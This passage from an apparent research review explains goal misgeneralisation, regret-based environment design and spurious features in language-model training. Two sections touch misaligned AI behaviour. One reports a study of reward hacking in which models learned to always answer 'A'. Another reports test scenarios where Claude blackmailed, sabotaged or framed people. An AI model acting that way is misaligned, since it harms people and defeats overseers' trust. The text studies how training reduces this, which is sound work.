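Finally, the agent must be able to see the level. The mouse from the earlier example cannot see the cheese and has time to visit only one of two places. Against an adversary, its best policy is to pick a place at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5 wherever the cheese is. If the cheese turns out to be in the corner in 90% of deployment levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.1. The random policy, which is the minimax one, therefore has 0.4 more regret than necessary, and the version of the theorem for environments where the agent cannot see the whole level adds exactly this gap to ε.

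A limited view can also stop learning early. Once the agent's regret in the worst levels is as low as it can get, the adversary keeps selecting those levels even if the agent could still improve in others. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed this in experiments in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They proposed a stricter objective that keeps the minimax guarantee but also requires sensible behaviour in the remaining levels, and agents trained with their algorithm kept learning.

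### Level replay and ACCEL

Researchers call the practical versions of this game unsupervised environment design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two, each of which keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels where the agent has recently done badly.

Prioritised level replay, in the "robust" form they used, alternates at random between two kinds of cycle:

1. In about two cycles out of three, the program generates 256 new levels from the ordinary training distribution, runs the current agent in them and estimates its regret. The agent does not learn from these runs. Levels with high estimates enter the buffer and push out those with the lowest.
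2. In the other cycles, the program draws 256 levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates. The draw favours levels that rank high for regret, with a small extra weight for levels that have not come up for a while.

This method can only repeat levels the generator has already produced. ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") can also make new ones. After each training cycle, it copies the levels it has just used, makes 12 small random edits to each copy, and estimates the agent's regret on each edited copy. It adds the copies with high regret to the buffer and may edit them again later.

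In the main experiments, an edit to a cheese maze could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it could not move the cheese or the dish. An edited copy of a distinguishing level was therefore nearly always distinguishing too, and no edit could make an ambiguous level distinguishing. The researchers chose these edits so that the method would still depend on the generator for its first distinguishing levels.

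### How a buffer raises the share

Replay could raise the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1% to a much larger figure. Suppose, for example, that the buffer starts with 4,096 random levels from the corner task, with α at 1%. About 38 of them are distinguishing levels where the mouse can reach the cheese. If the mouse always goes to the corner and the program can calculate regret exactly, regret is close to 1 in those 38 levels and close to zero in the rest.

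Each batch of 256 new levels adds 2.4 distinguishing levels to the buffer on average, and each one replaces an ambiguous level. After about 840 batches, half of the levels in the buffer are distinguishing. By then the agent has trained for 14 million steps, or 7% of a standard run. Because levels with high regret are drawn more often, distinguishing levels may make up most of the training batches well before they fill half of the buffer.

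When a larger share of the training levels are distinguishing, the mouse is rewarded more often for reaching cheese away from the corner. If it finds the cheese by accident in 5% of distinguishing levels, it earns such a reward about once every eight batches under domain randomisation with 1% distinguishing levels. When half of the training levels are distinguishing, it earns about six per batch.

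As the mouse learns to fetch the cheese from one area, its regret there falls, and levels with cheese elsewhere replace those levels in the buffer. Under domain randomisation, the mouse encounters cheese in the difficult squares no more often than before, even after it has learned to find it in most squares.

But replay can use only the levels the generator produces. In a run of 200 million training steps, it examines about 3.1 million new levels. The table shows how many of these are distinguishing levels with reachable cheese, and how much of the buffer they could fill if it kept them all.

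| Share of distinguishing levels in the generator (α) | Usable distinguishing levels in the whole run | Largest possible share of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,000 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 290 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 29 | 0.7% |

Even the last row shows a 700-fold increase over α, and the ranking could increase it further. But the agent would then train on the same 29 mazes repeatedly, and it might learn each maze individually without learning to look for cheese.

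ACCEL's edits relax this limit. If one distinguishing level enters the buffer and the agent keeps failing in it, every training cycle can produce an edited copy of it and each earlier copy. In the best case, the number of distinguishing levels doubles each cycle until it reaches the batch size of 256, then grows by 256 per cycle. They could fill the buffer after about 23 of the roughly 6,100 training cycles in a run. At an α of 0.001%, the generator takes on average about 7% of the run to produce the first usable distinguishing level, which leaves plenty of time for this growth.

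### Two ways to estimate regret

Both methods require an estimate of the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such estimates. The first subtracts the agent's current average return from the optimum, which a search algorithm can compute because these tasks are small. The second replaces the optimum with the highest return the agent has ever earned in that level. This second estimate requires no knowledge of the task, so it better represents what designers can do in practice.

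The practical estimate fails in the case that matters here, when the mouse has never found the cheese in some maze. Its best and average returns there are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero, the same as in a maze the mouse has mastered, and the level is likely to drop out of the buffer. The estimate can rise above zero only after the mouse has found the cheese at least once. With the computed optimum, the level stays in the buffer, and the mouse keeps getting chances to find the cheese.

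Both estimates of regret are zero in mazes where walls block the way to the cheese, because the best return there is zero. All the regret-based methods quickly removed such mazes from their buffers.

### Results in the three maze tasks

The regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except when they used the practical estimate of regret in the keys task. In each of the three tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found shares of distinguishing levels at which domain randomisation failed and regret-based methods succeeded. In the corner task, domain randomisation needed a share of about 10%, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% and some at lower shares.

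ACCEL with the computed optimum did best. It was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Replay with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall, as we would expect if it can neither create levels nor detect regret in levels where the agent has always failed.

The methods were also robust to the extra dish channels that had made domain randomisation much more likely to fail. Changing the number of channels hardly affected how often the adversary selected distinguishing levels. The extra channels make the dish easier for the network to follow, but the adversary can still detect the reward that the agent loses by following it.

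Theorem 2 implies that α should have no effect, but in the experiments the adversaries selected fewer distinguishing levels as α fell, and most methods eventually failed. Even some of the successful agents did badly when the cheese was in a few positions. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the practical adversaries are too weak for its guarantee to apply in full.

With the practical estimate of regret, neither replay nor ACCEL raised the share of distinguishing levels in the keys task, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The agent seldom earns a high return by luck in that task's distinguishing levels, so its best return so far is a poor estimate of what it could earn. Ambiguous levels have ten chests, which give it more chances of a lucky run. If the estimate therefore ranks ambiguous levels higher, ACCEL fills the buffer with copies of them. The same bias affected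 replay less because replay could not make copies of the wrong levels. A more powerful adversary therefore helps only if its estimate of regret is reasonably accurate.

Regret-based training also takes longer. One run in either cheese task took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, and a run in the keys task took about 110 minutes instead of 60. All methods had the same number of training steps, but replay and ACCEL used roughly another two steps per training step to evaluate levels. These extra steps take little time in a fast simulator. Where each step is slow, as on a physical robot, training could take closer to three times as long as domain randomisation.

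The extra time doesn't explain replay's better results, at least in the dish task, where the longest domain randomisation runs took about five hours and still did worse than replay at the smallest shares of distinguishing levels. At 0.01%, those runs contained about four times as many different distinguishing levels as a replay run generates. The advantage of replay must come from repeating such levels, which increases both their share and the number of times the agent trains on them. We can't tell from the experiment which matters more.

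### Edits that create distinguishing levels

If α is zero, there are no disambiguating levels for replay to find, and ACCEL can't create any with edits that leave the cheese in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested three other kinds of edit.

In one version of ACCEL, the last of the 12 edits reset the level's type, making it distinguishing with probability α and ambiguous otherwise. This version did worse than the original. When α is small, the reset turns nearly every copy of a distinguishing level into an ambiguous one, so distinguishing copies can't accumulate. In another version, each edit had a one in twelve chance of resetting the type, so about 35% of copies had no reset. This version did better than the first but worse than the original. These results support the explanation that much of ACCEL's advantage comes from copying the distinguishing levels it finds.

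In the third version, the last edit moved the cheese to a random square regardless of α. In the dish task, it moved the dish as well, and in the keys task, it made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralisation even when α was zero. The buffer filled with these levels whichever estimate of regret was used.

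An α of zero describes only the generator in this experiment. In the corner task, ACCEL evaluates as many edited levels as generated ones, and nearly all the edited ones have the cheese outside the corner, so about half of the candidates for the buffer are distinguishing. The result means that disambiguating data can come from an editor when the original source has none, not that an agent can learn the intended goal without such data.

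The editor does have to make changes that separate the intended goal from the proxy goal. Moving the cheese separates "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but moving walls never would. A designer who doesn't know the proxy goal would have to let the editor vary as many features of the environment as possible and use regret to identify the useful changes.

### Why selecting for low return fails

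It might seem simpler to select the levels where the agent earns the lowest return. That would avoid the need to estimate the best possible return, and a corner-seeking mouse does earn little in distinguishing levels. The corresponding objective is to maximise return on the worst distribution:

max over π of [ min over Λ of V(π; Λ) ].

But suppose some mazes have walls all around the cheese. Every policy earns zero there, so the adversary can hold any agent to zero by choosing only those mazes. All policies, including the corner-seeking one, then have the same worst-case return, and the agent has no incentive to do better in other mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, so every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze.

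Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the regret estimate in replay and two versions of ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return. In the corner task, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the buffer for most values of α, although they make up only about 18% of the ambiguous levels the generator produces. The trained agents did badly even in ambiguous levels, so they had failed to learn the task at all. The researchers suspect that the agents received no reward to learn from. Exact regret also favours levels where the agent earns nothing, but only if they are solvable, so a random detour may still succeed.

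If the best possible return were the same in every level, selecting for low return and selecting for high regret would pick the same levels. Removing every unsolvable maze in advance would nearly achieve this in the corner task, since even the most distant reachable cheese is worth about 0.88. In larger environments, telling whether a level is solvable may be as hard as finding its best return.

### Better estimates of regret

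The computed optimum made the regret-based methods much more reliable, but it is rarely available outside small games. Researchers use estimates instead, and these may not measure regret well. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates in a simulated robot that navigates by measuring distances to obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly by how often the robot solved them, from never to always. An estimate based on the best return so far correlated slightly with the robot's success rate and not at all with how much the robot could still learn from a level. As a result, much of the training went to levels that the robot had already mastered.

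They suspect the robot's predictions of its own return caused the problem, because the estimate subtracts the predicted return from the best return. The practical estimate in the cheese mazes subtracts the measured average return instead, and the mouse can see the whole maze, so this problem is probably smaller there. Selecting for regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it exactly.

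Their alternative is to select levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The same factor determined how fast the simple mouse learned under policy gradients. If the mouse finds the cheese in 5% of attempts at a distinguishing level, that level scores 0.048 and ranks above an ambiguous level that the mouse solves 98% of the time, which scores 0.020. But if the mouse finds the cheese in only 1% of attempts, the distinguishing level's score drops to 0.010 and it ranks below the ambiguous level. This method could therefore strengthen an occasional success, but it would neglect the levels where the mouse follows the proxy most consistently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied its effect on goal misgeneralisation.

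Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look for missed opportunities within an episode. Let V(s) be the return that the agent's current policy would earn from state s. In an environment without chance events, a lower limit on regret is

max over t of [ reward up to step t + γᵗ V(sₜ) ] − V(s₀),

where earlier rewards are discounted in the usual way. If the agent at some point reached a state that was worth more than its starting position, then an optimal policy could have earned at least that much. The method averages a version of this quantity over the episode, using the agent's learned predictions for V.

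The limit is informative when an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes wastes a good position. It would do little to identify a mouse that always ignores the cheese, because V would be close to zero in every square. Mead and colleagues also set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to avoid training on unsolvable levels, but this would discard any distinguishing level where the mouse has never found the cheese.

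*TRACED* (2025) adds a term to its estimate of regret for errors in predicting what happens after each action. Its argument that this improves the estimate relies on an upper limit for the regret that such errors cause. The regret they actually cause could be much smaller, in which case the added term would overstate regret.

### Convergence and larger environments

Even with exact regret, the agent and the adversary might never settle on a minimax policy, because each keeps changing in response to the other. Earlier guarantees for unsupervised environment design applied only if they converged. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) proved convergence for a version with a fixed set of levels. The adversary assigns a probability to each level and adjusts these probabilities much faster than the agent changes its policy. The adversary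 also gets a bonus for spreading probability across levels, which keeps it from jumping between single levels.

The proof guarantees that training will reach a policy that small gradient steps can hardly improve, but Theorem 2 requires more than that. In the simple model of the mouse, the gradient is only 0.01 when the mouse finds the cheese 1% of the time, even if every training level is distinguishing, so training could count as converged at that point. The set of levels must also include distinguishing ones from the start. In practice, Monette and colleagues usually let the set change during training, which the proof does not cover.

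They first tested their method in a maze task where they could calculate regret exactly. On the solvable mazes that each agent found hardest, agents trained with exact regret did much better than agents trained with any other method. A minimax objective should improve this kind of performance, and the result suggests that better optimisation could also reduce the blind spots in the cheese mazes. They also tested the approach in Craftax, a more complex game, but had to use other scores because exact regret was not available.

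Replay also has difficulty with larger levels. Mead and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent has to fetch a key first. Random mazes seldom require the key, so the important levels are rare, much like distinguishing levels. (An agent that fails in them lacks a skill and isn't necessarily pursuing a wrong goal.) In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, replay did extremely poorly with the older estimates and much better with their new one. In mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, both replay and ACCEL did much worse than a method that learns to build the maze while the agent explores it.

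That method takes about four times as long to train as replay or ACCEL. It also requires knowing which part of the level the agent is observing, which is easy in a grid but harder in a 3D game or on a robot. Mead and colleagues describe the environments in this field as small-scale toys, and replay did poorly when they made the mazes only a few squares wider.

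## Small shares of disambiguating examples in supervised learning and language models

The training data in supervised learning can be as ambiguous as the mouse's mazes. Suppose a model should label a sentence 1 if its main verb is in the "-ing" form and 0 otherwise. If all the training sentences labeled 1, and no others, contain the word "the", the model can predict every training label just by looking for "the". Only a sentence with one of these features and not the other can distinguish the verb rule from the "the" rule. The verb form is the target feature, which determines the label, and "the" is a spurious feature, which corresponds to the proxy goal. Here α is the share of training examples in which the two features point to different labels.

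### Labels and rewards

As in the mazes, relying on the proxy lowers training performance only slightly when α is small. At an α of 1%, a model that uses only the spurious feature still gets 99% of its training examples right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that supervised work on spurious correlations also assumes correct feedback on the rare disambiguating examples.

The main difference is that an agent has to find the reward, while a label gives the right answer whatever the model predicted. In the simple model of the mouse, distinguishing levels contributed αp(1 − p) to the gradient, where p was the chance of going to the cheese. If a label showed the mouse the right choice, and training raised the logarithm of p, as is usual in supervised learning, they would contribute

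α (1 − p).

The advantage of labels over rewards is largest when the mouse is nearly always wrong and so learns very little from rewards. With the same step size, a mouse that starts at a p of 5% would take 6.4 times as long to reach 50% with rewards as with labels, and one that starts at 1% would take 19 times as long. Other things being equal, we therefore expect agents to need larger shares of disambiguating examples than classifiers do.

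### How pretraining changed the share needed

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how small a share of disambiguating examples could stop a language model from relying on a spurious feature. The study used RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of text (pretraining) and then learns a particular task from labelled examples (fine-tuning).

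They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. The linguistic features were an "-ing" main verb, an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, and a grammatical construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features were the sentence's length, whether it was in title case, whether it contained "the", whether it began with "the", and whether "the" came before "a".

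In the fully ambiguous version of each task, both features predicted every label in a training set of 10,000 sentences. In the other versions, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the sentences had only one of the two features, and their labels matched the linguistic feature. The models went through the training set five times. All the test sentences separated the two features and came from templates not used in training, so a model could not succeed by memorising the training templates.

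The researchers pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text and also tested the public version of RoBERTa. They fine-tuned models 3,471 times in all. The table shows where the linguistic feature began to overtake the surface feature, averaged over the tasks.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating sentences at the switch | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 1% | More than 100 |
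| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way at 0% | None for some tasks |

More pretraining lowered the share of disambiguating examples needed, but the shares tested were too far apart to show by how much. Going from 10 million words of pretraining to 1 billion could have reduced it by a factor of ten or hardly at all. Even the public model followed the surface feature much of the time when the data was fully ambiguous.

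Models learned to represent most of the features with little pretraining, but needed far more text before they preferred the linguistic ones. When Warstadt and colleagues trained the models with little pretraining on unambiguous versions of the tasks, most did almost perfectly. The exceptions were the adjective and "eager to sleep" tasks, where models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly. The researchers left failed cases out of the main results.

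The share needed also depended on the pair of features. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without disambiguating data, but they strongly tended to follow title-style capitals rather than linguistic features. To follow irregular verbs rather than capitals, the public model needed only 10 disambiguating sentences, and the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the capitals but never learned to follow the verbs, which shows that evidence against a proxy can stop a model from using it without leading the model to learn the intended rule.

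These numbers are much smaller than those in the mazes, where agents still headed for the corner after about 14,500 distinguishing levels. But RoBERTa started with useful features and received a label for every sentence, while the maze agents started from random weights and had to find the cheese to get a reward.

Network size may also have contributed to the difference between the models, because Warstadt and colleagues chose it separately for each amount of pretraining text. *Think Twice* (2023) found that, with some exceptions, more pretraining data and larger models reduced reliance on shortcuts in question answering.

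### A stall at the accuracy of the spurious feature

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) uses a toy model to show how a spurious feature can delay learning. Each example has a spurious feature with two possible values and a target feature with d possible values, all equally common. The target feature determines the label. The spurious feature matches the label except in a middle range of target values, where it is random. It is wrong in a fraction ν of all examples, so a network that relies on it alone has an accuracy of 1 − ν.

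Chiang trained small linear networks on freshly drawn examples until they were 100% accurate. Before reaching that point, their accuracy tended to stall at 1 − ν. If ν is 4%, a developer who stopped training at 96% accuracy could get a network that used only the spurious feature. The table gives the average number of training steps when d is 500.

| Share where the spurious feature is wrong (ν) | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, pretrained |
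|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11,127 | 1,953 | 857 |
| 10% | 7,912 | 1,279 | 657 |
| 25% | 4,321 | 772 | 501 |
| 50% (no correlation) | 576 | 392 | 407 |

The spurious feature caused the delay at smaller ν. Its weights grew fastest at the start, and the network reached 100% only after the weights for the middle range had overtaken them. A smaller ν did not make any value of the target feature rarer, since each one appeared in about one example in 500. The networks eventually reached 100% at every ν, so in this model a small share slowed learning but did not prevent it.

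To imitate RoBERTa's pretraining, Chiang first trained the lower layer to predict the spurious feature from the target feature. This gave the network a substitute for the spurious feature that depended only on the target feature. Chiang proves that a perfect substitute carries at least as much information about the label as the spurious feature. With ν at 4%, pretraining more than halved the number of steps, but it did not help when the spurious feature was useless. This mechanism is one possible reason RoBERTa needed fewer disambiguating sentences after more pretraining, although real language models are far more complex.

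### How easily a model can extract each feature

Pretraining helps with some features more than others. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether how much evidence a model needs depends on how easily it can extract the target feature compared with the spurious one.

They started from a puzzling result involving a data set where models classify whether one sentence implies another. When the second sentence reused the words of the first, the label was "implies" in 90% of cases and something else in 10%. Despite these exceptions, a model called BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer." It could represent who followed whom, but it relied on the shared words.

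To measure extractability, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a feature from growing amounts of data and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. This number, the minimum description length or MDL, is small if the classifier quickly becomes accurate. The relative extractability of the target feature is

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target),

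which is above 1 when the target feature is easier to extract.

In a first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to detect, the network made no errors even if only 0.1% of the training data, or about 200 sequences, was disambiguating. When the target was "the first number equals the last", which was about a thousand times harder to detect by this measure, the network failed even when much of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

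The researchers then fine-tuned several language models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 tasks with different pairs of target and spurious features. Each training set had about 2,000 sentences, with disambiguating shares from 0% to 50%. For each task, they recorded the smallest share at which the model was almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation, which is −1 for a perfect inverse relation, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Some target features were so easy to extract that the models used them without any disambiguating examples.

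A developer who suspects a particular shortcut could therefore measure extractability before collecting data. But Lovering and colleagues did not vary a feature's extractability while holding everything else fixed, and they say they have not shown it to be the cause.

Their disambiguating examples contained the spurious feature without the target, but never the target without the spurious feature, so the rule "both features must be present" fitted all the training data. In the number task, some networks correctly handled sequences with both features but not sequences with only the target.

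### Rewards for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with rewards instead of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A second model rewarded it for writing positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

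The share of disambiguating prompts needed again rose as the target feature became harder to extract. The easiest task needed none, and three harder ones needed 1%, 5% and 50%. The relation that Lovering and colleagues found therefore also appears in reinforcement learning, at least when the reward is easy to find. GPT-2 could already write both positive and negative text, so unlike the mouse, it did not have to discover a new skill.

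In the hardest task, a large share of disambiguating data caused a different failure. At 50%, half of the prompts had only the spurious feature, a quarter had both features and a quarter had neither. Always writing negative text was therefore correct for 75% of prompts, and GPT-2 seems to have learned to do this. Adding more examples of the same kind would have made this response correct more often. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only runs in which training had partly succeeded.

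### Ambiguous examples and starting preferences

The ambiguous part of the data can also affect which rule a model learns. A verb agrees with its subject, but the subject is often also the nearest noun, so many sentences fit both a grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. "The dogs on the donkey play" fits only the grammatical rule, because the subject is "dogs" and the nearest noun is "donkey". *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) added unambiguous examples like this at rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. At low rates, the models began with the word-order rule, but above about 0.5% they gradually acquired the grammatical one.

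Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the task completely ambiguous and varied the kinds of sentence in the training data. One kind had a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinets are here". In training, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so either rule gave the right verb. At a 5% share of these sentences, most models failed to learn the grammatical rule, but as the share rose to 50%, most learned it. The researchers suggest that following such sentences requires a model to track grammatical structure, which makes the grammatical rule easier to use.

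Qin and colleagues studied a related task in which models turned statements into questions. They trained 50 models on each of several data mixtures, changing only the random seed. Every model whose behaviour stabilised ended with either 100% or 0% accuracy on unambiguous questions, and some mixtures produced both outcomes.

A mathematical model by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, shows how reinforcement learning can amplify a starting preference. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only the weights. Let wᵢ be the weight of policy i, rᵢ its average reward and R the average reward of the whole mixture. If wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

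wᵢ (rᵢ − R).

When two policies earn the same reward and worse policies keep R below it, the policy with more weight therefore grows faster. Training on ambiguous data thus increases the more likely policy's lead.

A small share of disambiguating data may not stop this at first. Suppose the intended policy starts with a weight of 10%, the proxy policy with 30%, and a policy that earns nothing with 60%. The intended policy earns 1 and the proxy earns 1 − αL, where L is the proxy's average loss on disambiguating examples. At first, the ratio of the proxy's weight to the intended policy's weight rises whenever αL is below 0.5. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that any policy earning less than the best one eventually loses all its weight. If α and L are above zero, the intended policy therefore ends up with all the weight, as in the Bayesian account, though training may stop long before then.

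### Language models fine-tuned on ambiguous data

Most of the 2025 and 2026 studies compare kinds of training data rather than look for the smallest share of disambiguating examples that works. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained ten language models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths questions. In one version of the data, the right answer was always option A, so α was zero, and in the other it could be any of the four options.

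After training on the first version, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A in 99% of test questions and got 26% right. After training on the second version, it got 67% right. The largest Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems even when the answer had always been A during training. But model size did not reliably predict the result, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 82% to 31%.

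Some models worked out the right number but still answered A. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did this on about 66% of test questions when another language model graded its responses, but on only 19% under a stricter numerical check. The models had kept much of their problem-solving ability, just as the corner-seeking mouse kept its ability to navigate.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions, about three-quarters of which had the right answer somewhere other than A. Only some recovered. In two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. Even a large share of disambiguating data may therefore be too little if it comes late and training is short. The training method could partly explain the slow recovery, because it compares several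 answers to the same question. If a model chooses A every time, all its answers earn the same reward, which gives no information about which option is better.

Training on disambiguating data first and ambiguous data later can also fail. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained language models on one language and then on English text that did not separate the grammatical rule from the nearest-noun rule. Either none or half of the first language's text was disambiguating, and the rest was ambiguous. They tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones, where guessing would score 50%.

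When the first language was also English, the mixture raised the score from 56.0% to 61.5%. With German it rose from 52.8% to 54.5%, and with Japanese only from 51.2% to 51.8%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used English in both stages but gave its words different codes in each stage. Evidence from one setting may have little effect in another, even when the same rule applies, unless the model represents the two settings similarly.

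In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on data where some examples had a spurious pattern, such as a date in every correct answer. They varied the share of examples with the pattern, but tested only 10% and 90%. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, especially when the correct response to every patterned example was "no answer", but in some maths tasks it was the same or slightly higher. Most of the other examples lacked the pattern rather than contradicting it, so a 90% share of spurious data is not equivalent to an α of 10%.

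*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method meant to work without disambiguating examples. It searches for the spurious factor inside the model and removes the part of each update that would increase reliance on it. The method reduced bias in three data sets without harming performance on the task. It depends on finding the right factor, since the labels alone do not show which feature the developer intended.

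### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

In the mazes, a distinguishing level only shows which action earns reward, while text can also explain why one action is better than another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of training for Anthropic's model Claude. They tested the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases.

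The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in situations that closely resembled the test. This reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Because the situations were of the same kind, the improvement came mainly from the changed responses.

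A set of conversations containing 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) worked as well as the largest of these, which contained 85 million. In the smaller set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, but the model itself never had an incentive to misbehave. The quality of the advice made a large difference. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

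The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on situations like the test. A likely reason is that an example of good behaviour without an explanation fits several rules. A model could learn "do not misbehave in this kind of story" or "do not harm people to reach a goal", and examples like the test fit both. An explanation can favour the second rule even if the situation differs from the test. The 10,000 original examples may therefore have done less to disambiguate the intended goal than they appeared to.

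Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In separate runs, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They do not claim that such training would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. They varied the content, quality and amount of the text rather than the share of explained examples within a fixed data set, so their percentages cannot be converted into a value of α.

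## When training cannot separate the goals

More distinguishing levels help only if a designer can produce them and reward them correctly. Sometimes nobody can produce them, because the situations that would separate the goals are too dangerous to set up or nobody has foreseen them. Sometimes the rewards are wrong in exactly those rare levels. A few competing goals, such as doing whatever earns reward, fit the reward in every level a designer could add, so for them α, the share of distinguishing levels, stays at zero.

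### Learning from levels without rewards

An editor that moves the cheese can create levels that distinguish the goals even when the original source has none, but it needs a simulator that gives the right reward in the new levels. Without such a simulator, the agent may still be able to recognize from unusual levels that its past rewards fit more than one goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried this in the platform game where agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", in five steps:

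1. An agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, which gave ACE examples of situations with and without reward. Each example combined the last two screen images with a bar showing the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. It saved the images from its first 50 steps and received no reward.
3. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.
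4. A person chose between the candidates by looking at a high-scoring image for each.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with random coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

The paper does not explain how ACE builds its candidates, but it groups ACE with "diversification" methods, which look for several models that fit the same training data in different ways. One such method, DivDis, trains a network to make several predictions at once and penalises predictions that carry the same information on unlabelled data. The unlabelled data matters because the two CoinRun candidates give the same values whenever the coin is at the right end.

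The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that randomly alternated between moving right and jumping right.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

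The standard agent's 59% is therefore almost entirely luck. Armstrong and colleagues think it did slightly better than the simple rule because it avoids monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall without stopping while the coin was behind it. The agent with the human choice turned back and took the coin.

Even that agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Nobody trained an agent on the correct reward in the same levels, so we can't tell how many of those coins could have been reached. The ACE agent also trained for an extra 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, although that is very little compared with the 200 million steps of the original training.

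The experiment shows that an agent may need little reward information once it has a list of candidate goals. Choosing between two candidates takes one yes-or-no answer, and choosing among a thousand takes about ten. But the intended goal has to be on the list. If the coin always sat on the same kind of platform, even in the unrewarded levels, the agent could not distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach that platform" using any image it had seen.

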